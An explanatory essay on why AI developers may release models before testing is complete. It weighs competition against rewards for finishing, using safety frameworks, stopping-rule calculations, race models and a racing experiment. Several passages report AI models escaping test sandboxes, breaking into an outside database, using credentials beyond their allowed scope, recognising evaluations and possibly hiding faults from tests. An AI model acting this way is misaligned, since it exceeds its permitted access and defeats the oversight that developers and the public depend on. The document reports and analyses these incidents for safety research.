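# Why AI developers release systems before testing is finished: competition between companies and financial rewards for finishing

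## What does it mean to release an AI system too early, and what pushes developers to do it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the large AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before deciding to use or release a new model, they evaluate it, which means testing it for dangerous abilities (such as helping a novice make a biological weapon), harmful behaviour and weak spots in its safeguards. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. Internal use means running it inside the company for research, coding or testing, and it can begin long before release or without any release. Either step is too early if the developer takes it before the evaluation gives adequate grounds for the decision.

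Critics usually blame two pressures. Competitive pressure is what a developer stands to lose by waiting, only because a rival may release first or pull ahead. A reward for finishing is money or career benefit that a company, team or employee gets from completing and shipping a system, whether or not a rival exists. The two often occur together, but a remedy for one may not affect the other. For example, if rules made rivals wait, employees who get a bonus for shipping would still have a reason to release early.

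### From a trained model to release

The steps vary between companies and tend to overlap. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides a model's path into three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, it reaches people and organisations more broadly. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

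Unlike cars or toys, which mostly endanger the people who buy them, AI models can endanger the public while only their developer is using them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the independent testing group METR, describes three ways this can happen: thieves may steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. A test just before public release comes too late for all three, so METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

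Events in July 2026 showed that METR was right. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI disclosed two incidents within days of each other, both involving models that the public could not use. In one, models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. California law and a New York law due to take effect in 2027 require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither sets a minimum standard for their safety practices.

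A company runs its own tests under its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

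Testing under this framework starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can ask for "deep dives". These include laboratory studies, outside assessments and red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. Much of the testing across the industry still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

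Outside testers get less time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the dates of one biological risk assessment. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the testers first got access to it.

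SecureBio's assessment led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening that catches dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate filtering programs switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. Versions with the full set of safeguards had blocked the requests all along, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals, which serve as a backup if a user defeats the filters or has permission to work without them. Each repair like this calls for another round of testing.

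Developers usually publish a model's system card, a report on its tests and known risks, when they release the model. These reports are long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on internal deployment, resistance to manipulation by users, false statements and deceptive behaviour, and reaches the abilities covered by the Preparedness Framework only on page 71. OpenAI commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to publishing such details when a model launches. An outsider who finds the evidence thin is therefore objecting to a decision the company has already made.

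### When is an evaluation complete?

A developer can finish every test on its list and still not know whether a model is safe enough. Some tests are good at ruling out an ability, because a model that fails the simple parts of a dangerous task probably cannot do the whole task. A high score is less conclusive, since a model may do well on a written test and badly at the real task, so developers then start slower testing with experts. Even a low score may not hold, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

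OpenAI's testing of Astra, the first model in the line that led to GPT-6.2 Astra, took weeks because the early results did not settle how capable the model was. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that month that the preliminary results were too strong to rule this out. It tightened its security and ran more evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer that had treated the August result as a pass would have handled a Critical model as if it were less capable.

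Testing is limited by access and money as well as time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers described sharing a single connection to a model and quickly hitting usage caps, and some said they now get days instead of weeks. Harder tests also cost more to build. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a tougher cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

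A different problem, which more testing time may not fix, is that some models recognise when they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but the new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

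Other failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A developer can therefore finish every planned test and still miss failures like these.

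Calling testing "complete" is a judgement that the evidence is good enough for the decision at hand, as developers acknowledge. OpenAI relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and released the model.

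Because deciding whether a system is ready takes judgement, pressure can influence the decision without anyone cancelling a test or hiding a result. A manager facing a deadline may accept evidence that would have seemed a little thin with another month available. Judgement can also lead a developer to hold a system back. In September 2026 OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems Saachi Jain said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits of its instructions and on telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quoted Jain on a trade-off, in which a model that keeps strictly within its authorisation may give up too easily when a task gets hard. Test scores can't determine the right balance between keeping within limits and persisting with a task, so developers have to judge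 it.

### Who decides, and who wants what

A company's top executives usually make the final decision to release a system. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. Safety staff can therefore advise against a release under these rules but cannot veto it. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

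Executives have reasons to weigh both sides, since they answer for both revenue and any disaster. Investors want growth, and they bear only part of the harm if a release goes wrong. Product staff want people to use what they have built. Safety staff have the job of finding reasons to wait, and some distrust their leaders. Anonymous employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Both companies answered that they were prepared to slow down, and Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

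Outside testers want time and access, which companies have mostly granted voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with companies. That may be changing somewhat, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had promised METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deeper access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord.

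The public gets useful products sooner if companies hurry, but it also bears much of the risk, which extends to people who never chose to use them. The public has no part in the decision to release and acts mainly through governments, often after the decision is made. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested that allegation, and it combines two motives that need separate treatment.

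### Telling the two pressures apart

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model at the end of the month, after two more weeks of expert testing. A rival then announces that it will start selling a comparable model next Tuesday. The developer moves its own launch to Monday and drops the remaining tests, because it expects customers to sign up with whichever company launches first. This is competitive pressure, since the developer would have kept its original date without the rival's announcement.

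Now suppose that a company set a launch date of 30 June back in winter. The team gets a bonus if it ships by then, or the company's next funding round depends on having the model on sale. On 20 June the testers find something odd and ask for three more weeks, but managers keep the date. They are hurrying because of the reward for finishing, not because of anything a rival has done.

Competition caused a developer to hurry if the developer would have taken more time without rivals, with everything else the same, including the pay, the investors and the customers. If it would have hurried anyway, the likely cause is a reward for finishing, though it might also have moved fast because it sincerely believed that the model was safe and that people needed it.

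In practice, competition and financial rewards are hard to separate, because rivals affect the rewards. An investor may insist on a June launch because another company is ahead. In such cases, it helps to estimate when the company would have launched without rivals. If it launches three weeks before testing is finished, but would have launched only one week early without rivals, competition accounts for two of the three weeks.

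Asking whether a company would still have released early without its rival can also mislead when either competition or a bonus would have been enough by itself. The company would have kept the same date for the bonus, so competition seems to have had no effect. Also asking whether it would have released early with the rival but without the bonus guards against that mistake. Nobody can run either experiment on a real company, so the evidence is indirect, such as a release date moved up the day after a rival's announcement or a contract that pays out on launch.

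Timing alone can establish little about whether a release was rushed, as the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before the stock market debut of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI was clearly under both competitive and financial pressure. But the launch also came nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the previous version, and four days after SecureBio delivered its final report. These dates fit a rushed release about as well as one that waited for testers to finish.

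## When does it pay a developer to stop testing, and how does a rival change the answer?

Dates like those of the GPT-6.2 Astra launch are hard to interpret because different motives can lead a company to stop testing on the same day. A simple calculation shows how. Each extra week of testing lowers the chance of releasing a model with a serious fault, but it also costs the developer money. A developer that looks only at its own costs should keep testing as long as another week saves more than it costs.

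### A rule for when to stop

Suppose that an untested model has a chance q0 of containing a serious fault that nobody has noticed, and that testing brings this chance down at a steady rate. After t weeks the chance is

q(t) = q0·e^(−kt)

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how productive the testing is. If k is 0.25, each week removes about 22% of whatever chance remains, so the early weeks do most of the work. Starting from 20%, the first week brings the chance down to 15.6%, while the tenth only takes it from 2.1% to 1.6%.

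Let L be the damage if the fault gets out, and s the share of that damage that the developer itself bears, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Let C be the cost to the developer of each week's delay. Testing for t weeks then has an expected cost of C·t + s·L·q(t). A little more testing adds to the first part at a rate of C a week and reduces the second at a rate of k·s·L·q(t), so the developer stops when the two rates are equal:

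k·s·L·q(t) = C

Solving for t gives the best time to stop, (1/k)·ln(k·s·L·q0/C), where ln is the natural logarithm. If C is larger than k·s·L·q0, testing costs more than it saves from the first day, and the developer releases the model untested.

Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model* credits a software testing rule of this form to Okumoto and Goel, who worked out in 1980 how long a company should look for bugs if a bug costs more to fix after release than before. Their formula uses the expected number of bugs in place of q0 and the extra cost of a late repair in place of s·L. It counts only the company's own costs. The share s matters for AI because a faulty model can also harm people whom the developer never has to compensate.

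### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose an untested model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, k is 0.25, and a fault that reaches release does $1,000m of damage, of which the developer pays half. Each week of delay costs $5m in staff and computing. At first, testing saves the developer money at a rate of $25m a week. The saving shrinks as the remaining risk shrinks, and after 6.4 weeks it has fallen to $5m a week, which only matches the cost of delay. The developer then releases the model with a 4% chance of a serious fault.

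If a rival announces a comparable model, the developer expects to lose another $10m in customers for every week it waits, so it stops testing after 2.0 weeks and leaves a 12% risk. If there is no rival, but an investor has promised a reward for finishing that shrinks by $5m for each week the launch slips, the developer stops after 3.7 weeks and leaves an 8% risk.

| Situation | Cost of a week's delay | Share of harm the developer counts | Weeks of testing | Risk left |
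|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, no reward | $5m | half | 6.4 | 4% |
| Reward for finishing only | $10m | half | 3.7 | 8% |
| Rival only | $15m | half | 2.0 | 12% |
| Rival and reward | $20m | half | 0.9 | 16% |
| No rival, no reward, all harm counted | $5m | all | 9.2 | 2% |

A developer that counted all the harm would test for 9.2 weeks. The developer in the first row stops almost three weeks earlier, even with no rival and no reward, because half of the damage falls on other people and the developer ignores that half. Economists call this an externality. Competition and bonuses make the problem worse, but removing them would not eliminate it.

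Any of four conditions could lead a developer to release after 3.7 weeks, so the date alone cannot show which one applied. The developer may have a reward for finishing worth $5m a week, or it may have no such reward but a weak rival that costs it $5m a week. It may have neither but bear a quarter of the damage instead of half. Or it may believe that the untested model had a 10% chance of a serious fault, not 20%.

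The distinction affects what a remedy can achieve. The developer with both a rival and a reward tests for less than a week. If a rule made the rival wait, it would test for 3.7 weeks, still well short of 6.4. If the investor dropped the payment but the rival remained, it would test for 2.0 weeks.

These results depend on the developer knowing q0 and k, which it has to estimate from the faults found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella tested the software version of the rule on the records of a project with 397 known faults, using assumed costs and updating the estimates as the faults came in. Stopping the first time the rule's condition for release was met cost about 21% more than stopping on the best date, which they could identify only afterwards. Waiting for another 20 checks cut the excess to about 5%. This is only one data set, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't act on the first estimate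 that favors release.

Under this rule, a developer whose tests are poor enough won't test at all. If k were 0.05 instead of 0.25, testing would save the developer in the first row only $5m a week even at the start, no more than the delay costs, so it would release the model with the full 20% risk. Better tests lower the remaining risk and let the developer finish sooner. Doubling k to 0.5 halves the remaining risk to 2% and shortens testing from 6.4 weeks to 4.6. If a model detects the tests and hides its faults, the developer can reach the stopping point with far more risk left than it thinks.

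### Racing for a single prize

The example treats the rival as a fixed cost of $10m a week. A real rival also chooses when to release, and its choice depends on what it expects the developer to do. Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995), in *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing*, noted that existing software release rules ignored competing producers, and modelled the problem as a game between two companies. Saito and Dohi (2020) returned to this version in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games*. The solution sought in these games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

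*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) applies a model of this kind to AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it succeeds itself and 1 − e if another team does, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

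Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n). If that figure is above 1, the team takes full precautions.

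If μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, and e, the enmity between teams, both equal 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because skill matters much more than risk-taking.

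Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about their capabilities, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

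This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assumed that a higher score improves a side's odds but doesn't guarantee victory. In their model, it is usually safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, because they may learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost decides the outcome.

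Armstrong and colleagues' model has a more basic limitation for comparing competition with financial reward, which is that it does not include time, so a team loses nothing through delay alone. A team without rivals would take full precautions, so the model assumes that competition causes all of the danger. It can explain why a team might benefit from cutting corners when a rival is close, but not how a bonus or an investor's deadline would affect that choice.

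In the stopping rule, each doubling of the damage L adds 2.8 weeks of testing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a very large disaster need not stop a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. This is because the catastrophe would hit every company, including those that held back.

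Suppose that whichever company releases first has a 10% chance of ruining both. A company that lets its rival go first faces the same 10% risk, so only the prize for being first affects its choice, however large the loss would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that danger need not restrain a race. In their model, an industry with more companies puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

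The 10% example relies on the rival going ahead whatever the company does. If the company's waiting would lead the rival to slow down too, it reduces the risk, and the size of the loss matters again.

### When companies can watch and answer each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each company chooses a development speed from 0, a complete pause, to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge. As that gap widens, the risk stays the same or grows.

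A company's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing means both companies go at full speed. Pacing means they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and the leader sometimes waits for the other to catch up.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate summarising the risk the companies would run by racing from a safe starting point. They race if it is below (1 − g)(α − β), where 1 − g is the extra speed they get from racing and α − β is the growth in profits when both advance together. The danger is then too small to outweigh that growth, so pacing would not be attractive even if the rival promised to slow down. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

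Between these values, either outcome can last. Both companies earn more if both pace, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A company with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up. If the rival raced throughout, slowing down would earn the company 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. Racing would earn it 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races.

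Competitive pressure is clearest in this middle range, where each company hurries because it cannot count on the other to wait. A credible agreement would make both better off. In the low range, a voluntary agreement would not benefit them, although they may still be endangering everyone else. In the model, a disaster matters to the companies only as lost profit. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to outsiders.

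Faster progress in safety, a higher risk of disaster and more patient companies all tend to favour pacing. An owner who wants quick returns can therefore make a race harder to stop, even though that impatience has nothing to do with the rival. Higher risk encourages restraint here, but it had no such effect in the argument about shared catastrophe. That argument assumes a winner-takes-all race, in which a company gets one chance to be first. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits continuously and can reward each other's restraint.

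Two companies can sustain pacing if each holds back as long as the other does and races forever once the other speeds up. For this threat to work, each company has to notice quickly when the other speeds up. Internal use makes this harder, since a rival may not know how capable a company's unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that each company's progress stays secret until it deploys the model, which it does after a fixed lag.

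A company that breaks away can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. If developing safely is half as fast as racing and the lag is six months, the company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead. If the risk of disaster is low, pacing can't last, however short the lag. At an intermediate risk, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, and at a high enough risk, it can last whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal progress.

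This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. When companies move repeatedly, information also lets them catch a rival that speeds up. Real companies move repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness seems more relevant to an ongoing market, though knowing that a rival is close may still tempt a company to cut a particular round of tests.

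More openness between rivals does not always prevent disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that cannot resume development once they stop. If news of a rival's stop arrives too slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make an early stop less likely, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

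### How much of the hurry comes from rivals?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the different motives for speed. Gan models three companies going through a "takeoff", the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A higher share ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

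The companies have three reasons to hurry. First, money is worth more the sooner it arrives, and Gan sets the discount rate at 3% a year. Second, each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds (a hazard externality). Third, the companies are competing for a commercial prize that makes up half of the value at stake, and one that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

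Gan compares these motives by how much danger must fall before a company would accept one more month of delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to offset discounting. A company acting alone gets only a third of the benefit of its own caution, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75%. The contest adds another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

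| Situation | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no contest for the prize | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the reduction in catastrophe risk depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first, as in the table, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction under the common rule. If each company is first made to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%. In that order, the contest accounts for 39% of the reduction. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65%.

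In the worked example, too, the effect of removing the rival depends on whether the developer already counts all the harm. With a rival and only half the harm counted, the developer left a 12% risk. With no rival and all the harm counted, it would leave 2%. Removing the rival first lowers the risk from 12% to 4%, which is eight of the ten percentage points. Counting all the harm first lowers it to 6%, and removing the rival then lowers it to 2%, which is only four of the ten. The rival and the uncounted harm amplify each other because a developer that bears half the harm responds twice as strongly to every dollar that speed brings in. There is therefore no uniquely right way to divide their joint effect between them.

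The contest's average share also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. It falls from 65% to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

The risk also rises with the number of companies. In the 75% case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies and 81% with four. If only one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe is then 57%, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a rule for all three would. Based on the model, Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

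The weakest point in the 65% figure is how Gan sets the strength of the contest. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, calculates that discounting and the hazard externality alone cannot explain such a high share, and makes the contest strong enough to explain the rest. This method uses no data on customers or market shares. As Gan acknowledges, the assumed speed largely determines how much of the month-by-month motive the contest appears to explain.

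Anything else that makes companies hurry ends up in the same residual. A reward for finishing would work like a higher discount rate, because the company loses something with every month of delay whether or not a rival exists. Suppose each company gained an extra 1% of its expected payoff for every month saved. Discounting, the reward and the externality would then account for 3.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, and the contest would need to account for only about 4.5 instead of 7.5, even though the companies would race at exactly the same speed. Gan's calculation thus can't show that competition matters more than financial reward, because it leaves such rewards out.

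The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe are scenario assumptions from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies. The calculation also fails under some plausible alternatives. No strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed speed if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In the second case, discounting and the externality alone push companies past the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5% to 10%. The survey question covers more than the risk in the model, but if the takeoff's chance of catastrophe were that low, the contest would have no role in explaining the assumed speed.

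Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoff. This is a serious omission for studying early release, because sales are a large part of what a company gains by launching. With revenue included, a company might slow its research to leave more computing power for paying customers, or hurry to have a better model to sell. Gan's model also fixes safety's share of computing power at 5%, and it covers months of research rather than the last weeks of testing before a launch.

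The mechanism survives these objections. A company that bears only part of the danger and gains customers by releasing first will accept more risk than it and its rivals would choose together. One company's restraint removes only part of that extra risk. The size of the effect remains unknown. All of these models also assume that the people in charge weigh risks and rewards correctly. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test that assumption by putting real people in a race.

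## Does competition make people cut corners when it is measured?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an online experiment in which paid strangers raced against each other. The 338 people in the analysis competed in pairs, each playing a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

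The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

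Each round also paid a small sum straight away, and Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than Safe whatever the rival did. For players who make the same choice in every round, the average earnings in units are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

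At 60%, the better of these two choices is to match the rival. If the rival plays Safe, Safe earns 59 and Unsafe earns 48.6. If the rival plays Unsafe, Safe earns 5.4 and Unsafe earns 27.2. Companies in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same problem, since each would hold back if it could count on the other to do so.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their gambles did not predict their choices.

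This is surprising, because going from 60% to 90% cuts the earnings of two Unsafe players by three quarters. A developer following the stopping rule would test for longer if a fault became more costly. But competition could also explain the lack of response. Even at 90%, a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe throughout earns more by doing the same (6.8 units) than by staying Safe (5.4).

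After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition, in which participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant and may not be due to the risk level, because the researchers ran the conditions at different times and 69% of the players in the 10% condition came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference.

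### Did falling behind drive the risk-taking?

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made from the second round on. Such exploratory analysis gives weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who looks at enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

Most clearly, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed regressions, the coefficient for the rival's previous choice was about 0.6, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

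The estimate was smaller in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play. The coefficient was 0.28, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs. But 0.28 could be too low, because strangers matched at random may come to behave alike by influencing each other.

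The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The expected pattern, in which players who are behind choose Unsafe more often, appears only when the regression lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. If both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but if the player had just chosen Unsafe, it was associated with roughly 20% higher odds. The 26% estimate is statistically significant only if the regression also includes the player's choice in the opening round (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without).

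The rules could also explain any risk-taking by players who were behind. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who had given up on winning could collect the extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. This would look like fear of falling behind, even though the player only wanted the extra money.

The title is stronger than the experiment supports. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their regressions show associations, not the causal effect of one round on the next. It would be more accurate to say in the title that people tended to match a rival's risk-taking.

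The experiment also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every participant had a rival. The extra 1.4 units a round was much like a reward for finishing, since players got it for choosing the faster option whatever the rival did. A group playing alone, with the same pay and the same risk of a setback, would have helped to separate the effect of competition from that of the reward.

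Both researchers later joined a team that ran the game with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in races of two to five players, after first checking whether they understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected earnings. Some choices also changed when the team supplied the correct arithmetic or relabelled the answers, although the game was the same.

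The seven models had no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's choices or to their own position, and adding more rivals did not consistently lead to more Unsafe play. These results provide little evidence about how people respond to competition, and they are a reason not to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants.

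### Scientists racing to publish

People racing for a few pounds may not behave like people whose careers are at stake. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied a much higher-stakes race among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams may work on the same protein without knowing of each other, and the team that publishes first gets more of the credit.

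In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations. They are also nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Scientists seem to expect a much larger drop in citations, of 59%, according to a passage from the same article quoted by iSchools, an association of university information schools. Some of them may therefore be rushing to avoid a citation penalty that is less than half as large as they think.

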